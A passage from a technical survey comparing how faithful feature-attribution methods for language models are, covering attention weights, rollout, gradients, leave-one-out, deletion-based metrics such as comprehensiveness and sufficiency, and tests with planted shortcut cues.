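This is the denoising version, with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. It needs two forward runs and one backward run for all components together. Since a backward run takes about as much compute as two forward runs, Nanda estimates that the method reduces compute by a factor of about 30,000. The approximation works reasonably well for small changes, such as one head's output, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at a position. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use it to score connections between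 components.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified saturated attention and cancellation as two reasons the linear estimate misses important components. Attention is saturated when, for example, a head scores one token at 10 and the only other token at 0, which gives the first a weight of 0.99995. If a patch lowers the first token's score to −10, its weight falls almost to 0, but the gradient at the starting point is so small that the estimate predicts a fall of only 0.0009. Cancellation occurs when, for example, a component has a direct effect of +5 and an effect of −4.5 through later layers, for a true total of 0.5. Overestimating the size of the second effect by 10% reduces the total to 0.05, so the component looks negligible.

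Kramár and colleagues reduced the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model. They also recommend using the estimates to choose candidates, then actually patching those. Even that can be a lot of work in a large model. In Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, a 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position.

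### When two inputs carry the same information

Suppose the output f is 1 if one or both of two words are present, and 0 otherwise. If we let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when their word is present and 0 when it is absent, then f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

Removing either word leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is also 0 at (1, 1), and the same holds for x₂. SmoothGrad doesn't help, because random noise moves the derivative up as often as down and the average stays at 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) gives each word 0.5, because both inputs rise together along the path and the derivative falls steadily from 1 to 0. These scores add up to the full output of 1.

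It might seem that integrated gradients simply handles this case better. A second function shows what it loses. Let g = x₁x₂, which is 1 only if both words are present:

| Score for each word at (1, 1) | Either word is enough (f) | Both words are needed (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, or noising one word | 0 | 1 |
| Plain gradient, or gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising one word from (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
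| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients gives 0.5 in both columns, so it doesn't distinguish a word the model could do without from one it needs. Leave-one-out and denoising do, but each gives 0 to words that matter in one of the two cases. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes a similar comparison and concludes that removing one feature at a time better explains each feature in isolation, while integrated gradients better captures their joint effect. The methods it compares all give the same scores only when the model behaves linearly.

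The same difficulty arises inside transformers, where a backup head may take over when another head fails. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the heads that a language model needs to retrieve information from long texts. It describes a negligible change under noising as the sign of a dispensable head. That holds for one head at a time, but removing two heads that do the same job could still break the behaviour.

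### What a disagreement with attention can mean

Experimenters often treat one of these scores as the truth and count attention's departures from it as errors. Bau Lab's course page on attribution, *Week 7*, labels ablation "ground truth", although it also warns that removing tokens produces unnatural inputs. The label is accurate in the narrow sense that leave-one-out measures exactly what happens when one token is removed, but this does not make the score a measure of the token's importance in every other sense. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers.

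That goes too far when someone has a specific question. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model would decide differently if "she" were "he" can make the replacement and run the model. If the attention weights suggest a different answer, they are misleading on that point. Without such a question, a disagreement between scores could come from the attention weights, a redundant token, the baseline or the way deletion redistributes weight.

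Suppose attention gives two words 0.5 each and leave-one-out gives both 0. Erasing the two words together can help explain the disagreement. If the output changes, the model relied on the pair, and leave-one-out missed it because either word was enough. If the output stays the same, attention went to words that this answer did not need, at least while the rest of the text was there. Testing every pair in a 100-token text takes 4,950 runs, and the number grows quickly with group size. Li and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a model's decision.

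## Agreement with other methods as a test

In 2019, Jain and Wallace set the pattern for comparing attention with other importance scores. They trained models to classify film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about a text, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main models were bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. For contrast, they also trained simpler averaging models, in which no information moves between words before the attention layer.

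For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient times input and by leave-one-out, ignoring the sign of the last two. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of words and checks whether two methods put them in the same order:

```
tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs
```

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A value of 0.40 means that 70 percent of pairs are in the same order. The table gives average values for some of the datasets, with a range where the result differed between classes.

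| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent | Attention and gradient, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
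| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

In the recurrent models, attention agreed only modestly with gradient and leave-one-out scores. Those two scores agreed more with each other than with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, except on SNLI. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent layer was the cause, because it mixes information from other words into each position before the model computes attention.

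The averaging models fit that explanation, but their high correlation with gradients comes partly from how the gradients were computed. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when taking gradients, so in an averaging model, a word's gradient score is its attention weight multiplied by a factor for the word itself. This makes the two rankings similar. Leave-one-out scores have no such built-in link to attention, but their correlation with it was also about 0.375 higher in the averaging models than in the recurrent ones.

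Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights of trained models and searched for very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. Both methods often changed the heat map without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that this detaches the weights from the model that computes them, and that searching separately for each text leaves too much freedom. When they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, the weights diverged less. They found the correlation experiments convincing, but they also found that giving every word equal weight barely hurt the 20 Newsgroups classifier, lowering its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.942 to 0.934. The lowest correlations in the table therefore come from a model that hardly needed its attention weights. In the diabetes classifier, where equal weights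 lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706, the correlations were higher but still below 0.5.

### Raw attention, rollout and flow in a transformer

Abnar and Zuidema used the same kind of test to argue for rollout. They trained a small 6-layer transformer to read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb should be singular or plural, which it did with 96 percent accuracy. They then scored each word by input gradients and by blank-out, a form of leave-one-out that replaces the word with an "unknown" token.

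Attention flow, a third score tested alongside raw attention and rollout, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from an input token to the final position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the route.

The table shows the average correlation over 2,000 sentences. Abnar and Zuidema used Spearman's coefficient, which correlates the words' positions in the two rankings and usually gives larger values than Kendall's tau.

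| Score | Compared with | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Blank-out | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | Blank-out | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | Blank-out | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Raw attention | Gradients | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | Gradients | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
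| Flow | Gradients | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. But first-layer raw attention agrees with it almost as well as they do, at 0.69, so the size of rollout's advantage depends on which layer's raw attention it is compared with. Agreement also varied a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of about 0.25 for rollout and up to 0.52 for raw attention.

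The advantage nearly vanished on another task. When DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was trained to classify the sentiment of SST sentences, all three scores correlated with gradients at only 0.08 to 0.14. Rollout and flow correlated slightly better in the later layers, but with 100 sentences and standard deviations of about 0.2, that difference could be due to chance.

### Do the other methods agree with each other?

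If gradients, erasure and similar methods broadly agreed, attention's departure from them would be suspicious. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, checked this on five datasets, using 500 texts from each. Their five comparison methods were:

- LIME, which masks random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs
- integrated gradients
- DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a baseline input
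- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two approximations of the Shapley value that build on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.

The attention scores were raw weights in a recurrent model and rollout scores in DistilBERT. The averages below are of Kendall's tau and exclude pairs in which one method builds on the other.

| Comparison | Recurrent model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Other methods with each other | 0.43 | 0.11 |
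| Attention with the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In the recurrent model, attention agrees with the other methods less than they agree with each other, as Jain and Wallace found. In DistilBERT, attention rollout agrees with the other methods slightly more than they agree with each other. Attention's agreement with the other methods is nearly the same in both models, so the result differs because the other methods agree less with each other in DistilBERT. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which are supposed to approximate the same quantity, had a tau of only 0.04 for DistilBERT on SST.

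In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They also measured disagreement on tables, text and images, and found that it was generally worse for text than for tables.

### What follows if the comparator may be wrong

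Poor agreement with another score counts against attention only if that score is right, or at least closer to right than attention. Jain and Wallace thought that consistently poor agreement with several measures, such as gradients and leave-one-out, should worry anyone relying on attention, though they did not claim that these measures were the truth. Their argument is reasonable for their recurrent models, where the comparators agreed fairly well with each other, but it is weak for DistilBERT, where the average tau among the comparators was 0.11. With agreement that low, at most one comparator could be close to a single correct ranking, and even a perfect score would disagree with most of the others.

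Two methods can agree and both be wrong. When two words carry the same information, leave-one-out and gradient times input agree perfectly, but both miss the pair's importance. So rollout's higher correlation with blank-out and gradients shows that its scores resemble theirs, including their errors.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that a trained model can have only one ranking of importance for a decision, so when methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. This holds only if the methods are meant to measure the same thing. Leave-one-out and the plain gradient measure different things, so both can be correct while ranking the words differently. Even the Shapley value has several versions. One replaces absent features with reference values, and another averages over the values they are likely to have, given the rest of the input. Sarpong and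 Commey note that these two are equivalent only if the features are independent. Words in a sentence depend on each other, so the two versions can give different results.

Part of the disagreement seems to come from the models. Jukić and colleagues retrained their models with a penalty that kept each word's internal vector close to its original embedding. Average tau among the non-attention methods rose from 0.50 to 0.68 for the recurrent model on SST and from 0.15 to 0.33 for DistilBERT, while classification performance generally stayed similar. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing and suggests that mixing causes problems for gradient-based methods as well as for attention.

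Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate explanations. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, suggests having people check whether explanations match human intuition for a particular use. That would measure how plausible the explanations are, but it wouldn't show whether attention is faithful.

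### How unimportant words affect a rank correlation

The argument also depends on rank correlation being a fair measure of agreement. Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. Jukić and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented sets of scores, A and B, for a short film review. This report adds set C to show the opposite error.

| Word | A | B | C |
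|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| old | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Japanese | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| movie | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Rashomon | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| great | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

A and B both single out "great", while C gives it nothing and singles out "is". Yet tau suggests that A agrees with C and disagrees with B:

| Measure of agreement | A and B | A and C |
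|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | −0.43 | 0.43 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | −0.17 |
| Overlap of the top word | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overlap of the top three words | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Of the 21 pairs of words, 15 do not include "great". B reverses the order of all 15 and C preserves it, so these pairs determine the result.

The problem grows with the length of the text. In a 100-word text with five important words, 4,465 of the 4,950 pairs consist of two unimportant words. If two methods agreed completely on the five and ordered the rest at random, tau would average about 0.10. With five important words in a 19-word sentence, the average length in SST, it would average about 0.47. Jain and Wallace's 0.38 to 0.40 on SST could therefore result from either good or poor agreement on the important words.

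There is also evidence that the fine order of attention scores is unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared attention-based rankings across ten slightly different versions of a language model. With random noise added to the model's parameters, 88 percent of 59 pairs of neighbouring words changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. With fine-tuning, which altered the parameters much less, the figure was 14.5 percent.

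Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words could add noise, but replied that noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, and that correlation was higher. Their reply assumes that every method orders the unimportant words randomly. But where a model is roughly linear, gradient times input and leave-one-out estimate the same small effects, so they can agree even on the order of words that hardly matter. Attention could then have a lower tau without missing any important word.

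*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) still prefers rank correlation, because methods express their scores on different scales, but concedes that many unimportant features may distort it. Jukić and colleagues recommend the Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves and gives large ones more influence. The Pearson correlation between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on DistilBERT was 0.20 to 0.27, while Kendall's tau was 0.10 to 0.13. Much of that gap arises because the two coefficients have different scales. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.27 corresponds to a tau of about 0.17. Unimportant words therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement between these two methods.

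### Comparing only the top words

Another option is to take the k highest-scoring words from each method and count how many they share. This is closer to how people use explanations, since 21 of the 25 data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues called the set of top features the most critical information. It also ignores the order of the words at the bottom. But the result depends on k. In the example, A agrees with B when k = 1 but agrees better with C when k = 3, because two of the three top words don't matter.

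Chance overlap also depends on k. Two random selections of k words from a text of n words share a fraction k/n on average. Krishna and colleagues set k to 11 for news texts, a quarter of the average length, so chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.25. Plain gradients and gradient times input reached an overlap of 0.61 in a recurrent model. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists.

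*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) sets k separately for each sentence and method, as the number of words that score above both the sentence average and their two neighbours. In DistilBERT, integrated gradients and gradient times input then agreed better with other methods than they did when k was fixed at a very small number. A fixed k of four or five worked nearly as well, since people had marked about four words per sentence as important.

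Neither study included attention, so neither shows whether attention picks out the same top words as other methods, a possibility Jain and Wallace left open. Even a high overlap would show only that two methods select the same words, so Serrano and Smith (2019) removed the most attended items and checked whether the model's decision changed.

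## Deletion tests and their flaws

Deletion tests evaluate a ranking by removing the top-ranked tokens and measuring how the model's behaviour changes, so they do not rely on a second method that may be wrong. However, the result depends on how the experimenter removes the tokens and how many they remove at once.

### Zeroing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested models that sort questions by topic or predict a review's rating. Without changing the text, they set weights in the last attention layer to zero and scaled up the remaining weights to keep their sum at 1. This tests only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering that layer, whatever words those vectors represent.

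Removing the most attended item usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But many of the differences in effect were close to zero, even when the two items' attention weights differed by 0.4. In recurrent models whose last layer attends to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84 to 90 percent of texts. This is probably partly because the texts are redundant. A question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

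Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the decision changed. They compared four orders: by attention weight, by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each weight, by the product of weight and gradient, and at random. A better ranking should need fewer removals. Attention often beat the random order, but in every model that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion that mixing is the cause.

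The test somewhat favours gradients, because zeroing a weight changes the output by roughly the weight times its gradient. Ranking weights by that product therefore comes close to predicting the test's own result. Yet ranking by the gradient alone worked almost as well, which suggests that the size of the weights added little. Even with the better rankings, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the words in recurrent models, too many for a useful explanation, and they did not test transformers.

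### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Counting removals works for a classifier with a few classes, but almost any change can alter the next word a language model produces. Later experiments mostly measure a change in probability instead. The benchmark *ERASER* (2019) brought together datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering, in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. It also set out metrics for explanations, two of which became standard deletion tests:

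```
comprehensiveness(k) = f(x) − f(x without the top k tokens)
sufficiency(k)       = f(x) − f(only the top k tokens)
```

Here f is the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing its top tokens lowers f substantially, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those tokens leaves f almost unchanged. Experimenters usually average over several values of k, such as 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens.

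Suppose a classifier gives the review "A funny and charming film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One method ranks "charming" first and "funny" second, while another ranks "film" first and "charming" second. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Top words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
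| charming, funny | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| film, charming | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Averaged over one and two words, the first method has a comprehensiveness of 0.25 and a sufficiency of 0.06. The second has 0.07 and 0.22, so it does worse on both. Removing "charming" alone lowers the model's output by only 0.10, but removing it with "funny" lowers it by 0.40. Deleting words in groups can therefore reveal a dependence that leave-one-out understates, provided the ranking puts both words near the top.

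### Rollout, norms and ALTI

Atanasova and colleagues (2020) used a related measure in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They masked a growing share of the top-ranked tokens, up to 90 percent, and tracked how fast the classifier's performance fell. According to Ferrando and colleagues, gradient-based methods did better than the other kinds in that study.

Ferrando and colleagues then used comprehensiveness and sufficiency to test their own method, ALTI. The table gives both measures, in that order, for sentiment classification on SST-2, a two-class version of SST.

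| Score | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.076 / 0.179 | 0.152 / 0.147 |
| Rollout of norm-weighted contributions | 0.134 / 0.180 | 0.168 / 0.135 | 0.157 / 0.152 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.223 / 0.074 | 0.295 / 0.048 |
| ALTI, Euclidean distance | 0.300 / 0.045 | 0.230 / 0.075 | 0.292 / 0.051 |
| ALTI, standard version | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.269 / 0.057 | 0.332 / 0.034 |

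Using vector lengths instead of weights improved rollout in BERT and RoBERTa but made almost no difference in DistilBERT. Lengths alone fell short because they ignore direction. The Euclidean version of ALTI takes direction into account by comparing each contribution with the whole attention output. It is otherwise much like the norm-weighted score, measuring vectors in the same way and multiplying its tables across layers. In BERT, the change raised comprehensiveness from 0.134 to 0.30.

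The standard version of ALTI also had the best comprehensiveness on longer film reviews from IMDB, with 0.308 in BERT compared with 0.214 for integrated gradients and 0.090 for rollout. These results are strong, but they come from the method's developers. The comparison also includes no random ranking, so it does not show whether rollout's 0.074 is better than chance.

### Words that count against the answer

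None of the scores in that table has a sign, so a word that lowers the probability of the predicted class can still rank near the top. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for this error. They take the token with the largest score, ignoring its sign, and measure the effect of removing it. A violation occurs when the score and the effect have opposite signs:

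```
score(j) · [ f(x) − f(x without j) ] < 0
```

Attention weights are never negative, so raw attention is in violation whenever removing the token with the highest weight makes the model more confident. In one restaurant review that a model classified as negative, raw attention marked both "good service" and "horrible garbage" as support for that classification.

Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, setting attention to it to zero, and replacing it with a mask. Two of the models they tested were transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images. The others had simpler attention layers, mostly on top of recurrent or convolutional networks.

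| Score | Violations, simpler models | Violations, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Norm-weighted attention | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Rollout | not applicable | 43.4% |
| Gradient times input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention times its gradient, one layer | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention times its gradient, all layers | not applicable | 21.2% |

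In the transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores at this test. It did much better on comprehensiveness, at 0.136 compared with 0.028 for random scores. Removing its top tokens as a group tended to lower the model's confidence, even though removing only the highest-ranked one often raised it. Signed scores do not reliably prevent violations either, since gradient times input produced them in half of the cases.

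Liu and colleagues conclude that a score must be able to show direction, but their own breakdown suggests that this is only part of the explanation. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31 percent, and multiplying it by the full gradient cut this to 2 percent. Using only the gradient's sign gave 16 percent, and using only its size, which is never negative, gave 15 percent. On news articles, size alone did better than sign alone, with 7 percent compared with 18. Raw attention therefore fails partly because it picks the wrong token.

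How serious a violation is depends on how people read the heat map. A word that counted against the answer should be shaded dark if shading only means that a word had influence. But readers usually take the shaded words as the reasons for the answer, so shading that word misleads them.

### Text the model has never seen

Deleting words leaves fragments such as "A and film", which are unlike the text a model trained on. The output may then change because the input is strange, rather than because the missing words mattered. Ferrando and colleagues defend the two standard metrics by citing Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), who found that these metrics score faithful explanations above random ones more reliably than other common deletion measures do. The two metrics are still affected by the strangeness of the input.

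One remedy is to remove the top-ranked tokens from all the texts, train a new model on what is left and measure how much accuracy falls. The new model has been trained on texts with gaps, so unfamiliar input no longer explains the drop. But it may have learned to rely on different words from the original model. Its accuracy therefore shows how much useful information the removed tokens held, and only indirectly whether the original model used them. A milder version, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes the original model on altered inputs before the test. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *ICE* that this fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters and a separate round of training for each dataset.

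Zhao and Shan (2024) proposed soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use all the scores instead of a cut-off. In the soft sufficiency test, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of keeping its embedding, and otherwise the embedding becomes all zeros. In the soft comprehensiveness test, the same word has a 20 percent chance of keeping its embedding. They scaled both tests so that higher is better.

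This creates a new problem, because a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measured the effect on IMDB reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on soft sufficiency, raw attention kept 17 and got 0.052, and value zeroing kept 8 and got 0.032. On soft sufficiency, random scores beat every method except the paper's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words.

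Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes every method keep the same share of words on average. For example, five words with scores of 0.81, 0.64, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 would keep 1.75 words on average. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which keeps 2.5 words, or half. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 percent and compute the area under the resulting curve.

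With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency in all three language models Huang and Chan tested. In the largest, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, raw attention from the last layer had the highest, at 0.619, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the other methods and 0.51 for random scores. Raw attention came second on comprehensiveness, with 0.416, behind Grad-ELLM's 0.420. In their main experiments, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers in Grad-ELLM for each dataset and model based on how well the method scored, so a small lead for Grad-ELLM is weak evidence that it is better.

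These results are much more favourable to raw attention than the older ones, but they have limits. In one of the two smaller models, attention's average comprehensiveness was slightly below that of random scores, because of a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained, which is a lot for an explanation. The experimenters repeated the test on the smaller models with attention weights frozen at their original values, so that removing one word could not shift attention to others. Several other methods then did consistently better than raw attention.

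### Comparing with random words

Basu and Chakraborty keep the altered inputs but give every explanation a random opponent. Their ICE framework takes the top 20 percent of tokens, removes the rest and computes how much of the prediction survives:

```
retention = [ f(top tokens only) − f(empty text) ] / [ f(x) − f(empty text) ]
```

In the example of the funny and charming film, suppose the classifier gives an empty text a probability of 0.50. Keeping "charming" and "funny" then retains (0.88 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 95 percent. ICE repeats the calculation for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of these sets that the explanation beats, so a useless ranking should score about 50 percent.

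Random sets also leave fragments behind, so any general effect of strange text should cancel out. To check this, Basu and Chakraborty ran the test on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They either deleted the remaining tokens or replaced them with passages from other texts in the dataset. The second method, infill, keeps the length and look of normal text but may introduce new clues. The table gives some of the win rates for attention averaged over all layers and heads.

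| Model | Task | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Does one sentence follow from another? (e-SNLI) | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Does one sentence follow from another? (e-SNLI) | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | Long film reviews (IMDB) | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 68.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-2 | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 60.6 | 52.4 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the choice between deletion and infill determines whether attention looks excellent or worse than chance. The gap is usually much smaller, with a median of 1.7 points across the three datasets of short texts. But the gaps show that random opponents do not fully cancel the effects of altering the text. Replacing tokens with a symbol for unknown words had an even larger effect. In a check on 100 SST-2 sentences, attention's win rate in GPT-2 fell from 59.8 with deletion to 12.9 with this symbol. Basu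 and Chakraborty recommend reporting both deletion and infill, and trusting a result more when they agree.

With deletion, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and English task. Basu and Chakraborty call any win rate below 50 "anti-faithful" and count 18 such results out of 56, 14 for gradients and 4 for attention. That label is too strong for most of them, since only two, both for gradients, were below 40 and several were within a point or two of chance. In the clearest failures, gradients selected an opening "a" rather than words such as "gorgeous".

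In three models on e-SNLI, the win rates also had almost no correlation (below 0.04) with plausibility, which is how well the chosen tokens matched the words people had marked.

### Do deletion tests favour deletion methods?

Ferrando and colleagues also report Zaman and Belinkov's (2022) objection that comprehensiveness and sufficiency favour methods that themselves alter the input. When only one token is removed (k = 1), no method can beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness, because leave-one-out by definition ranks first the token whose removal lowers the output most. It may lose this advantage when several tokens are removed at once, because their effects may overlap. The bias does not favour attention over gradients or gradients over attention, since neither method deletes anything.

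*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) directly tests two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the model's output score, dividing it among the inputs layer by layer. At each attention step, AttnLRP divides the credit between the attention weights and the value vectors, while CP-LRP holds the weights fixed and sends all the credit through the value vectors.

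The table compares these methods in BERT by their correlation with leave-one-out scores and by their deletion gap. To measure the gap, You et al. removed tokens step by step, once from the bottom of the ranking and once from the top. The gap is how much better the model's output held up when the lowest-ranked tokens were removed first, so higher is better.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Deletion gap, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion gap, IMDB |
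|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Leave-one-out is a deletion method, but both versions of relevance propagation outperformed it on the deletion test. Their deletion gaps were slightly larger than leave-one-out's on SST and twice as large on the longer IMDB reviews. Long reviews contain more words that repeat the same opinion, so removing one word at a time reveals less. Deletion tests with many tokens therefore do not simply favour deletion methods. Rollout also beat integrated gradients here, the reverse of what Ferrando and colleagues found for BERT on similar data.

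The gap between the two versions on SST supports treating attention weights as fixed when dividing credit. Applying the CP-LRP rule to only some layers helped most when those were the middle and later layers. AttnLRP has a further weakness, which You and colleagues demonstrate with a product of three inputs, 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. The method splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors. If a network computes (2 · 3) · 4, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 · (3 · 4), they get 12, 6 and 6, although the two networks always give the same output. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

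AttnLRP had a larger deletion gap than CP-LRP on SST, even though it agreed much less with leave-one-out. Removing words one at a time and removing them in groups therefore favour different methods, even with the same model and texts. Neither result shows which method identified the decisive word. An experimenter can check that only in texts where the decisive word is known beforehand.

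## Tests in which the right answer is planted or fixed by grammar

Researchers can know the decisive word beforehand by planting it as the only cue that predicts the label, then confirming that the trained model uses it. Grammar allows a similar test on ordinary sentences, because some words must agree with a particular earlier word.

### Confirming that the model uses the cue

A model may not use a cue even if the cue matches the label perfectly. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the animal. The set's creators had treated the background as the right answer, since a model could classify the pictures from it. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these pictures did well with the background alone and also with the animal alone, so it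 was unclear which one it normally used.

Their remedy is to scramble the labels before planting the cue. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, which limits how well a model can do without the cue:

```
expected accuracy without the cue ≤ max(r, 1 − r)
```

At r = 0.5 the original content doesn't help predict the label, so a model with 97 percent accuracy must be relying on the cue. At r = 0.8 the same accuracy shows only that the model uses the cue for some inputs. A model can also use the absence of a cue. If only positive pictures carry a watermark, the model can recognise negative ones by the empty corner, so a heat map that highlights that corner may be correct.

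Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, keep the original task and add the cue to it:

1. Choose a type of cue, such as a made-up token that determines the label.
2. Insert the cue into copies of real texts, label these copies by the cue and add them to the real data. Build a separate test set in which every text contains the cue.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
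4. Check that the first model gets nearly 100 percent on the cue test set and the second about 50 percent.
5. Score the tokens of each test text with every method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the cue tokens.

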